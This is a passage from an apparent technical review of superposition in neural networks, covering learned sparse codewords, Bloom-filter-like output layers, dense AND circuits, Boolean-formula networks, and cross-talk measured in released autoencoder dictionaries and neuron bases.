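Whether the network computes 100 functions therefore depends on how much error a later layer can tolerate. If small errors everywhere are acceptable, it computes all 100. But its squared error would be lower if it computed 50 and ignored the rest.

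The autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues shared dimensions even though they were trained on the squared error. Shi and colleagues caution that this contrast does not show that training a network to compute with features generally requires something different from training it to represent them. One likely reason for the contrast is the position of the ReLU. In the autoencoder, the ReLU comes after the readout and can remove interference from the output. Here it comes before a linear readout, so nothing removes the interference afterward.

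### The code that training found

The weights from features to neurons fall into two groups. Most are slightly negative, about −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has a large weight. Every codeword has between five and seven neurons, with a mean of 5.5, and every neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords, with a mean of 10.9. The code is therefore nearly biregular, although the loss has no term for codewords or for spreading them equally across neurons.

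Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether these neurons identify the feature. For every pair of features with equally long codewords, they copied the activations that one feature produces onto the other feature's neurons. In every case, the largest output was then the other feature's. The decoder's output therefore depends on which neurons are active, and the small differences in their activations do not change which feature has the largest output.

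The decoder's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the linear map that comes closest to undoing the encoder. Because the codewords overlap little, the decoder reads each feature mostly from the neurons in its codeword.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same codeword lengths, the same two groups of weights and the same decoder when they restored the random embedding from the original task but left out the residual connection. They also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were again nearly even across features, but they did not check whether it used similar codewords.

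They regard the network as an example of the sparse binary codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for computation in superposition. The resemblance is limited, because Hänni and colleagues' AND layer relies on shared neurons to combine features, whereas here each output depends on only one feature and shared neurons only cause errors. The network still computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

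### Replacing the trained code with a designed one

To find out which properties of the code matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduced the network to its codewords and three numbers: the weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword, the weight from a feature to all other neurons, and the scale of a pseudoinverse decoder. With the trained codewords, this simplified network had 1.13 times the fourth-power loss of the trained network. They then replaced the trained codewords with their own.

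| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random, five neurons each | 1.90 |
| Biregular, five neurons each | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps minimized | 1.36 |
| Biregular, with overlaps minimized | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords | 1.13 |

To reduce the overlaps, they repeatedly picked two features at random and swapped a neuron from one codeword with a neuron from the other. They kept each swap that did not increase the sum of squared overlaps, which is the sum a block design minimizes.

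Small overlaps matter more than equal loads. Training produced a good code, since the trained codewords do about as well as the best designed ones. But a simple procedure with a random start builds a code that does just as well, so the particular choice of codewords hardly matters.

No designed code matched the full trained network, and part of the gap comes from the individual encoder weights. Letting each weight vary freely, while keeping the trained codewords and a pseudoinverse decoder, reduced the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times that of the trained network. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, and this correlation of −0.82 accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Yet the best weights for a biregular code vary almost as much, even though all its neurons serve the same number of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not know what this variation does.

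The rest of the gap comes from the decoder. Replacing the trained decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15 percent. But a network that used a pseudoinverse decoder throughout training had a loss only 5 percent higher than the original. Most of the 15 percent therefore arises because the encoder had adapted to the trained decoder, which differs slightly from the pseudoinverse.

### Why the codewords have five or six neurons

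Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report enough figures to compare the code with the limits from design theory, though they do not make the comparison themselves. In a packing, each of the 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs of neurons can occur in at most one codeword. A codeword of five neurons uses 10 of these pairs, one of six uses 15, and one of seven uses 21.

The reported averages imply that the trained code has between 545 and 547 large weights in total. With lengths from five to seven, the codewords then use between 1,226 and 1,258 pairs of neurons. Fifty neurons form only 1,225 distinct pairs, so at least one pair must occur twice. The trained code is almost exactly at the limit for codewords that share at most one neuron. Its 100 features fall between the 120 that the Johnson bound allows for codewords of five neurons and the 75 it allows for codewords of six.

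A random code with codewords of the same lengths would give the same count while repeating some pairs and leaving others out, so this count does not show that the code uses its pairs evenly. Comparison with the designed codes does give evidence of small overlaps, because the trained codewords performed like the biregular ones with minimized overlaps and much better than those whose overlaps had not been minimized.

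The codewords are also much shorter than those of a Bloom filter, whose optimal length is w = 0.69 N/k, or about 35 neurons for one active feature and 17 for two. A Bloom filter fails only when the codewords of the active features together cover every neuron in another feature's codeword. A packing with codewords of five neurons prevents this for any four active features, so longer codewords would gain little here.

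Partial coverage matters when the network has to output graded values. Suppose one feature has value 1 and another has value −1, so the correct outputs are 1 and 0. On every neuron the two features share, the negative input cancels the positive one and the neuron outputs 0. Two random codewords of w neurons each share on average a fraction w/N of their neurons. The positive feature therefore loses about 11 percent of its signal when w = 5.5, 34 percent when w = 17 and 70 percent when w = 35. A linear decoder cannot correct this for all values, because the strength of either feature cannot be recovered from neurons that output 0.

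When codewords are very short, a single shared neuron makes up a large part of each one and can cause a large error. Training on the fourth power of the error penalizes large errors heavily. This may be why the codewords are about as long as they can be without any two sharing more than one neuron, and why five was the best length among the designed codes.

### Results from 400 networks

Hector Borobia and colleagues repeated the comparison between losses on a larger scale in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. Their 400 networks vary in the loss, the number of neurons, the number of features and the activation probability. They include untrained random codes and networks in which only the decoder was trainable. The main series has twice as many features as neurons, and each feature is active with probability 0.01.

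For each feature, they calculated how many features can be active before a linear rule with a threshold fails to detect it. They treated features as on or off and used the neurons' inputs, before the ReLU. A linear rule fails when some average of activation patterns with the feature present equals some average of patterns without it. To find such a collision, write the feature's direction as a combination of the others,

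$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} z_j w_j , \qquad |z_j| \leq 1 .$$

Let P be the sum of the positive coefficients and Q the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Moving the negative terms to the left side gives a collision between inputs with up to 1 + Q active features, including feature i, and inputs with up to P active features, excluding feature i. The frontier of feature i is the smallest value of max(P, 1 + Q), and a linear rule works as long as the number of active features is below the frontier. In the 120-degree code, for example, $w_1 = -w_2 - w_3$, so P = 0, Q = 2 and the frontier is 3, which means a linear rule can handle two active features but not three.

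This frontier is practical to compute exactly, unlike the restricted isometry property, because each feature requires only one linear program. The table gives the average frontier of the worst feature in each network.

| Neurons | Features | Trained on fourth power | Untrained random code | Trained on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.00 |
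| 200 | 400 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 800 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.07 |

A frontier of 4.49 means that a linear rule can detect every feature when at most four are active. A packing with five-neuron codewords guarantees the same number for the cover decoder. The networks trained on the square fail with two active features or fewer. They give the ignored features very short directions, which small amounts of the other features can reproduce.

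The same difference appears in the networks' distance from the rank-trace floor, which is the minimum possible cross-talk. Even with the best linear readout, the networks trained on the square have 19 to 32 times this minimum, while those trained on the fourth power are within 0.1 percent of it. The excess over the floor measures how unevenly a code divides leverage among its features, so it is large, as expected, for a code that covers only half its features. Random codes also come close to the floor, so the frontier is better evidence of what training adds.

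Before training the networks with 400 neurons, Borobia and colleagues fitted a curve to the three smaller sizes and predicted a frontier of 10.79. The measured value was 10.51, or 2.6 percent lower. The close match confirms that the frontier grows smoothly over this range, but it is a weak test of any particular formula because the curve had two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three points.

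Training also gave a smaller relative advantage in the larger networks. The trained frontier was 42 percent higher than that of a random code at 50 neurons, but only 18 percent higher at 400. The absolute gap peaked at 200 neurons and then shrank. The theory does not rule out better codes. If equiangular tight frames existed at these four sizes, a single ReLU step could handle 5, 7, 10 and 14 active features, whereas linear rules for the trained codes can handle 4, 6, 8 and 10. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for 50,000 steps, so the larger ones may have needed more training.

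Increasing the number of features per neuron from two to four lowered the frontier, as expected, from 6.02 to 4.31 at 100 neurons and from 8.04 to 5.62 at 200. Doubling the activation probability during training did not raise it.

Another comparison helps explain the decoder that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. When Borobia and colleagues froze a random code and trained only its decoder, it had nearly twice the cross-talk of the best linear readout. Training had still worked, since at 100 neurons the decoder's loss was less than a quarter of what the pseudoinverse would have given. When they trained the code and decoder together, cross-talk was only about 2 percent above the best possible. A near-pseudoinverse decoder is therefore not the best choice for every code, but training can shape a code for which it works well.

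The frontier overstates what the next layer can do, because that layer receives the activations after the ReLU. Borobia and colleagues sampled inputs to networks with 50 neurons and estimated that the ReLU lowers the frontier by about 0.9 for codes trained on the fourth power and about 2 for untrained codes. Training thus seems to produce codes that lose less in the ReLU and also have less harmful overlap.

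## Networks trained on sets and logic

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has to output a graded value for each feature. Researchers have also trained small networks to give discrete answers, such as which words belong to a set or whether two names match. Some of these networks learned sparse codewords, while others connected every neuron to every feature. Much of the difference comes from whether the task makes it useful for features to share neurons.

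### A set of tokens from a large vocabulary

A language model assigns a probability to every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. It calculates these probabilities from a single activation vector that usually has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so there are many distributions it cannot produce. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. But most of the probability usually goes to a few tokens, and *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

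Their proof shows that suitable activations exist, but calculating them requires inverting a matrix that changes with every input. Gibson, who designed the ping-pong construction, thought a trained network was unlikely to do this and looked for the method it would use instead. In the 2026 post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a residual connection. Each input is a sum of the learned embeddings of k random tokens, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network should give each of these tokens a probability of 1/k, regardless of the multipliers, and every other token zero.

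The learned input weights fall into two well-separated groups. For each token, the large positive weights connect it to a sparse, seemingly random set of neurons, which serves as the token's codeword.

Gibson explains the network using a hand-built version in which each entry of the residual stream has its own hidden neuron. Let $x_t$ be the sum of the multipliers of all input tokens whose codewords contain neuron t. If every multiplier is at least c, then

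$$x_t - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - c)$$

equals c when at least one input token uses neuron t, and 0 when none does. The hidden layer thus removes any excess above c, and what remains marks the union of the active codewords. Each token's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability, is proportional to how many neurons in its codeword belong to the union. Every input token has a complete match, so they all get the same highest logit.

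The trained weights fit this account closely. The output weights are strongly negative exactly where the input weights are strongly positive, as subtracting the excess requires. Gibson also found that the residual stream's entries in the union varied widely before the hidden layer, partly because several tokens had added to some of them, but lay in a narrow range after it.

### False positives and near misses

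Like a Bloom filter, the network occasionally produces a false positive, when the union covers the codeword of a token that was not in the input. This token then gets the same logit as the real ones, so k + 1 tokens share the probability almost equally. With k = 10, the combined probability of the correct tokens would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.91. Gibson found a separate, rare cluster of inputs with this kind of drop. In the post's example, the false token's codeword was completely covered, and it had about the same probability as the correct tokens.

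Several other tokens on the same input had codewords with just one neuron outside the union, and these near misses all received similar small probabilities. The construction predicts this because each uncovered neuron should lower the logit by the same gap, g. One uncovered neuron therefore multiplies a token's probability by $e^{-g}$, and two multiply it by $e^{-2g}$. Near misses tend to accompany false positives because both are more likely when the union is large.

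The training loss also suits a decoder that, like a Bloom filter, produces false positives but never misses an active feature, because misses raise the loss far more. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution is from the target. One false positive adds only ln((k + 1)/k), or about 0.10 for k = 10. Giving one correct token a hundredth of the probability of the others adds about 0.36, and this amount grows without limit as that token's probability approaches zero.

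Gibson's explanation is incomplete. The large weights in a codeword vary, whereas the construction makes them all equal. Adding up the main contributions to the logits also predicts a less uniform distribution than the network produces, so something else must be evening out the probabilities. Gibson did not prove that the entries in the union are always separated from the others before the hidden layer, although they were on every input Gibson examined. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that nearly the same questions remain open for their own network, including why its weights are uneven and why it does better than designed networks.

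Another open question is whether the codewords have the best length for a Bloom filter, at which half the neurons would belong to the union on a typical input. The answer would help show whether training found an efficient Bloom filter or only a code that works in a similar way.

### When active codewords should overlap

Gibson noticed that the codewords of the tokens in a given input should overlap as much as possible, because their union is then smaller and less likely to cover another codeword. Most of the theory so far instead treats overlap between features as harmful.

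The affine plane with 12 features on nine neurons shows the effect. Its three rows don't overlap, and when all three are active, the cover decoder reports all 12 features. The codewords 1-2-3, 1-4-7 and 3-5-7 overlap in pairs and cover only six neurons. No other codeword fits inside those six, so the decoder makes no error. The 72 sets of three features that cause no false reports are exactly those whose codewords meet in pairs at three different neurons.

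This does not make a high overlap desirable for the code as a whole, because an inactive token is also easier to cover when it shares many neurons with active ones, and in Gibson's task all tokens are equally likely to be active. In real text, a network could give overlapping codewords to tokens that usually occur together. This would keep the union small on common inputs but make one token harder to rule out when the other appears without it.

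Overlap between active tokens is harmless here because the network's computation depends only on whether a neuron is in the union. Overlap can, however, distort graded values like those in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network.

### How the error falls with width

Gibson argues that the average error falls much faster with width when errors are rare but complete than in ordinary superposition, where every readout has a small error. At the best codeword length, a Bloom filter's false-positive rate is about $0.62^{N/k}$, so reducing it tenfold takes only about $4.8k$ extra neurons. With $k = 20$ active tokens, a layer of 700 neurons would need to grow to about 800. A linear readout has a mean squared error of about $k/N$, so the same reduction would require 7,000 neurons.

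Part of the gain comes from the task, because the network only has to separate present tokens from absent ones. Thresholding a linear readout also makes errors exponentially rare. For active features with value 1, the probability that interference reaches one half falls roughly as $e^{-N/(8k)}$, while the Bloom filter's false-positive rate falls as $e^{-0.48N/k}$. The Bloom filter therefore needs about a quarter of the width for the same error rate. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the gain over an unthresholded readout. Gibson describes only one trained network, which is not enough to show how the error of trained networks changes with width.

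The use of equal probabilities makes the task seem more artificial than it is. Once a network has separated the top tokens from the rest, it can adjust their relative probabilities with extra neurons, and the number needed does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. When Gibson trained a network to produce arbitrary distributions over the top tokens, the network learned the same kind of hidden layer.

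Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters to produce their output. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, reports a related behavior in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. Some heads in GPT-2 and Pythia appear to test whether the current token has occurred before. One head's errors followed the curve expected of a Bloom filter as the number of different tokens grew. Two others had false-positive rates of at most 4 percent with 180 different tokens, although their internal vectors have only 64 entries. A 64-bit Bloom filter with that many tokens would report more than 90 percent of absent tokens as present. But an attention head can compare the current token with each earlier one without compressing them all into one union, so its low error rate is not evidence of Gibson's mechanism.

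### A dense circuit for the AND of every pair

Adam Newgas trained a network on the pairwise-AND problem in 2025 to see whether it would learn anything like Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction. The main setup in *Compressed Computation* has 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 on-off features, exactly three of which are active on each input. A linear readout with separate weights for each pair has to recover all 4,950 ANDs. The input features are not in superposition, so the only difficulty is the shortage of neurons.

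The trained weights again took two values, but neither was close to zero. In a representative neuron, about 75 percent of the features had a weight of 0.1 and the rest had a weight of −0.25. The average weight was therefore close to zero even though every neuron responded to every feature.

To read the AND of two features, the readout divides the neurons into four classes by the signs of their weights for those features. The table gives each class's activation when the bias is 0.05 and no other features are active.

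| Active features | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative | Combined readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the average activations of the two classes with matching signs, subtracts those of the two classes with different signs, and multiplies the result by 4. Without the ReLU, the contributions of the two features would always cancel. The bend in the ReLU prevents this only when both features are active. Hänni and colleagues' network with random Gaussian weights uses essentially the same readout.

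Different readout weights can give other logical functions of the same two features. XOR, which is true when exactly one feature is active, requires larger readout weights than AND, so weight decay would tend to discourage the XOR readout.

### Why dense weights can win

Other active features add noise to these readings. A dense circuit can average this noise over all its neurons, whereas the sparse construction averages only over the few neurons connected to both features.

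A calculation that is not in Newgas's paper shows the size of the effect. With the weights above and three active features, a neuron fires only if its weights for all three are positive. For 1,000 neurons, the average reading is then 1.05 for a true AND and 0 for a false one. In a sparse alternative, each feature connects to 10 percent of the neurons, so each pair of features shares about ten neurons. The typical errors of the two circuits are as follows.

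| Active features in the pair | Dense circuit | Sparse circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| One | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The dense circuit is better when at least one feature in the pair is active and worse when neither is. Newgas weighted the training loss so that the three cases (both features active, one active, neither active) counted equally, which favors the dense circuit. Some such weighting is necessary because only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true on any input. Without it, a network that always answered 0 would have a lower squared error than either circuit.

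For larger networks, Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading is of order $k^2/N$ in the dense circuit and $k/(\sqrt N \log^2 F)$ in the sparse one. The dense circuit should therefore have the lower variance as long as $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N/\log^2 F$. Newgas says that this analysis relies on approximations, and it does not predict where the change between circuits occurs in small networks. For 1,000 neurons and 100 features, $\sqrt N/\log^2 F$ is only about 1.5 with natural logarithms, yet training produced the dense circuit for three active features.

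At this size, Hänni and colleagues' formula gives a connection probability of 0.67, so their construction would not be sparse either. Newgas's result therefore does not contradict their theorem, which describes how the required width grows in very large layers. But his result does show that a design chosen to make a proof easy can be a poor guide to what a network learns in training.

Weight decay also favors dense weights, because many small weights have a smaller total square than a few large ones with the same sum. The network stayed dense even when it had 4,950 or more neurons, enough to give every pair its own. But with ten or more active features, the circuit often broke down, especially in layers with no more neurons than features. Some networks then output about 0.4 for each active feature in a pair. Others left the first layer close to its random starting weights and relied on the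 readout.

Newgas also froze a random first layer and trained only the readout, which again learned to separate the neurons by their weights for the two features. The two-valued weights of a trained first layer lowered the loss by only a constant factor compared with the random one. The random layer therefore already provided most of the ability to compute ANDs, and training it mainly improved accuracy.

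### Codes in networks trained on Boolean formulas

A network that has to compute ANDs of only certain pairs of inputs can arrange its weights around those pairs. Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit trained small networks on Boolean formulas and looked for these arrangements in the signs of the weights. They call their theory feature channel coding. A feature channel is a set of neurons on which the inputs to one logical condition share a code, much like the output channels in Adler and Shavit's hand-built network.

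The formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" has two clauses. To look for a channel for the first clause, a researcher can mark the neurons to which x₁ has a positive weight and those to which x₂ does. If both inputs have positive weights to the same neurons, and these neurons have negative biases, each neuron can fire when both inputs are active and stay silent when only one is. The shared pattern of signs is then the clause's codeword. The second clause can have a different codeword that uses some of the same neurons.

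*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* reports that this method completely explained several small trained networks from their weights and biases alone. It doesn't require sampling activations or training a second network to find features. Working from the weights and biases has an advantage over looking at the inputs that most activate each neuron, because a neuron shared by several channels appears to respond to unrelated things.

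In one example, a network with 16 neurons for eight clauses learned overlapping codes, although it could have given each clause two neurons of its own. With 16 neurons, the eight codewords have to overlap if their average length is more than two. Longer codewords may make the output more reliable, or the random starting weights may have put several clauses on the same neurons, as in the incidental polysemanticity that Lecomte and colleagues found. Overlap in the weights therefore does not show that a network has run out of neurons.

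The method suits networks in which each input belongs to only a few clauses. In Newgas's network, each feature belongs to 99 pairs, so its weights cannot match those of every partner. Any two features share many positive weights by chance, and the AND appears only in the differences among the four classes of neurons. The method also uses only the signs of the weights, although varying their sizes improved the performance of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network.

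Adler, Alistarh and Shavit use the codes to explain how many features a network can compute with low error for a given number of parameters. Interference grows as more channels share the same neurons, so computing more features accurately takes a larger network. They suggest that this relationship lies behind many scaling laws, which describe how the performance of large models improves with size. Researchers can test the explanation in small Boolean networks by counting the clauses. The connection to large models is still a hypothesis, because scaling laws usually measure the loss on text, and nobody has a list of the features that a language model must compute to lower it.

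### Names that cancel out

The network that recognizes eight athletes from their first and last names has an even simpler output, since it only has to decide whether the names match. Its hand-built version is a regular code, with three neurons per athlete and four athletes per neuron. This design needs two more neurons each time the number of athletes doubles, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

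The trained network only partly followed this plan. Some of its neurons instead gave matching names opposite weights, which cancel out. The researchers also trained two-neuron networks with leaky ReLUs, which let through a small part of any negative input. With negative starting weights, training reliably found the canceling solution. Other starting weights also worked, but the researchers had to help training get past poor solutions, for instance by sharply changing the learning rate.

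After the network had found this solution, randomly changing its weights by about 10 percent lowered its accuracy, but further training brought it back to a perfect solution. Networks had more trouble recovering from larger changes.

The canceling solution discards the athlete's identity, and the task does not reward keeping it. A test of whether networks learn codewords must therefore require an output that depends on the feature's identity.

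### Task, decoder and density

The networks differ both in how they read their neurons and in how many neurons each feature uses.

| Task | Decoder | Learned code |
|---|---|---|
| Give k tokens equal probability | Softmax over matches with the union of codewords | Sparse codewords of large positive weights |
| Compute the AND of every pair | Linear readout with separate weights for each pair | Dense, with about 75 percent of weights positive and 25 percent negative |
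| Evaluate a Boolean formula | Weighted sum of neurons | Overlapping channels, visible in the signs of the weights |
| Decide whether two names match | Weighted sum with a threshold | Partly shared codewords, partly opposite weights that cancel |

The tokens in Gibson's task never have to interact, so a neuron shared by an active and an inactive token can only make the inactive one harder to rule out. The same is true of the features in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, where each codeword uses about 11 percent of the neurons. Both tasks favor codewords that use few enough neurons to keep the features distinguishable.

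An AND needs neurons that respond to both of its inputs. If each feature in a layer of 1,000 neurons used a random 11 percent of them, two features would share only about 12 neurons. In Newgas's network, two features both have positive weights on about 560 neurons, and the readout also uses all the others. When a formula has only a few clauses, the network can align the codewords of inputs that appear in the same clause and keep the rest apart.

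The theory's argument for sparse, regular codewords therefore applies mainly to layers that store features or process them one at a time. In a layer that combines many pairs of features, dense weights may be more efficient, and a researcher who looks only for small sets of strongly connected neurons could miss the computation.

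## Overlap and neuron sharing in released models

Researchers have no list of a released language model's features, so they study its weights, dictionaries of directions fitted to its activations, the behavior of individual neurons, and the model's response to disturbances.

### Cross-talk in 40 released matrices

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions, which make up its dictionary. A dictionary usually has more directions than the activations have dimensions, so the rank-trace floor limits how well a linear readout can separate the directions. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia and colleagues compared 24 published dictionaries with this floor. They also measured 16 weight matrices from the MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) of LFM2.5-350M, a small language model that combines convolution with attention.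 Each column of these matrices is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream.

The 40 matrices have 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension. Borobia and colleagues scaled every direction to length one, because rescaling a direction changes its leverage, and used the best linear readout for each code. Random codes of the same shapes nearly reach the minimum cross-talk, but the 40 released matrices have 1.0055 to 1.2018 times that minimum.

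The largest excess came from a dictionary for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 16 features per dimension. At the floor, the root-mean-square cross-talk between two of its features would be 0.0151. An excess of 20 percent in the mean square raises this to 0.0166. With 50 other features active at values of 1 or −1, the typical noise in a readout would rise only modestly, from 0.107 to 0.117.

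The excess cross-talk comes from uneven leverage, so some features do much worse than average. The standard deviation of leverage was 9 to 47 percent of the mean in the released matrices and 0.5 to 2 percent in the random codes. In a code with 16 features per dimension, a feature with average leverage has a total squared cross-talk of 15, while a feature with half that leverage has 31.

A feature with low leverage is also easy for other features to imitate. Of all the ways to write its direction as a combination of the others, the one with the smallest coefficients satisfies

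$$\sum_{j\neq i} z_j^2 = \frac{\ell_i}{1-\ell_i} .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of these coefficients sum to at most $\sqrt{(F-1)\,\ell_i/(1-\ell_i)}$. If the leverage is at most one half, the frontier, where linear rules start to fail, is therefore at most 1 plus this amount. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the frontier is at most 67 active features at average leverage and 33 at a quarter of the average.

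Borobia and colleagues used a bound based on leverage and found that every released matrix reaches guaranteed failure with fewer active features than a random code of the same shape. Each matrix has at least one feature for which every linear rule fails once 13 to 45 features are active, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for the random code. These thresholds describe the worst possible combinations of active features. At the numbers of active features for which the dictionaries were designed, the same bound already guarantees worst-case failure for nearly every feature of the random codes, so anyone who uses such a dictionary relies on typical inputs being much easier than the worst ones.

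### The source of the excess

Fitting an autoencoder might produce uneven leverage regardless of the activations. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had released two sets of dictionaries that allow a test of this. One set was trained on activations from ten layers of the language model SmolLM2-135M, and the other on activations from the same layers of a copy with random weights. The data and training recipe were the same for both.

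The dictionaries for the random copy had 1.0038 to 1.0065 times the minimum cross-talk, while those for the trained model had at least 1.0105 times the minimum at all ten layers. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned, since the fitting procedure alone produces very little of it. Their conclusion is based on one pair of models, the only such pair they knew of.

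The comparison doesn't identify which learned property causes the excess, but correlated features are one candidate. The autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text placed related words in nearby directions, and many directions crowded into a few dimensions must each have low leverage. If correlation is the cause, some of the extra cross-talk could come from features that help reconstruct one another. Leverage alone cannot distinguish this helpful overlap from harmful overlap.

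The ratio depended far more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 but 1.0178 at the last layer, although other model families did not show the same pattern across layers. At one layer of Pythia-160m, dictionaries with 5, 43 and 85 features per dimension all had ratios between 1.067 and 1.075.

Some directions in a dictionary may be dead, meaning no input activates them. They still affect the leverage of every other direction, so two autoencoders that compute the same function can get different scores. The widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain dead directions. Removing them would require activations from the original models, but Borobia and colleagues used only the released matrices.

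### Dictionaries and the network's own features

The three Pythia dictionaries describe the same layer, but the largest has sixteen times as many features as the smallest. At most one of these counts can be the number of features the layer represents, and perhaps none is. Whoever trains a dictionary chooses its ratio F/N, so the ratio cannot show how heavily the model shares its dimensions.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionary size and sparsity as cutoffs that the analysis tool imposes. In its example, a "scientist" feature in a small dictionary splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. The paper argues that a good cutoff should match the finest distinctions the network has learned, but nobody knows in advance how fine those are.

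The 16 MLP matrices avoid this difficulty because they are part of the model itself. They are also above the floor, by 2.4 percent at the last layer and 0.8 percent at the one before it. But treating each column as a feature assumes that each neuron writes exactly one feature, and whether that is true is part of what researchers want to find out.

Large overlaps can also be harmless if the features involved never occur together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one component on a later one through the residual stream. Unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them simply because they share dimensions. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Earlier work at Anthropic on Claude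 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together in millions of tokens. The rank-trace floor counts such pairs the same as any others, so a model could be well above the floor with little harm to its predictions.

### Overlap and the loss of wider models

If overlap does reduce accuracy, widening a model should lower its loss. Shi and colleagues cite *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), in which Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore propose that superposition explains neural scaling laws.

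The bounds on overlap suggest one way such a law could arise. With random directions and k other features active at values of 1 or −1, the squared interference in one readout is about k/N. If part of a model's loss were proportional to this interference, doubling the width would halve that part.

Even a good fit to the 1/N law would not show that training had arranged the features well, because random codes and the best possible codes follow nearly the same law when F is much larger than N. It also would not show how many features there were, because the smallest possible average squared overlap rises only from 0.90/N with ten features per dimension to 0.99/N with a hundred.

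The 1/N law also depends on the decoder. If later layers use thresholds to suppress small interference, errors can fall exponentially with width instead. A language model's loss measures its token predictions, so relating it to squared readout error requires an additional assumption. Wider models usually have more layers and more training data, which also lower the loss.

A more direct test would be to change the interference while keeping the model's size fixed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites a 2025 study by Linghao Kong and colleagues in which reducing interference between features improved performance at a fixed number of parameters. This supports a causal link between interference and performance, but not a particular scaling law.

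### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron received 0. An OpenAI project that year rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project, argued that these results were misleading.

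In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation must be for an auditor to ignore it, and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough guide.

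Cammarata also reexamined InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car. Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder similarly stored the sum of two correlated features when it had one direction for both. Merging related features loses some of the distinctions between them, which a sparse code keeps by giving each feature a different set of neurons.

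In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the functions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. They traced the circuits that make each neuron fire and that use its output, then grouped these circuits by function. Most neurons had either a single function or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage as opposed to random text.

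Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. This suggests that not every neuron mixes many unrelated features, since an autoencoder that separated them should give a sparser description. But equal sparsity could also mean that the autoencoders failed to find the right features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others. The activations for different concepts fell into ranges that overlapped little, so the strength of a neuron's response helped to identify the concept. Codewords that list only which neurons are on would omit this information.

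### The number of neurons used per token

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

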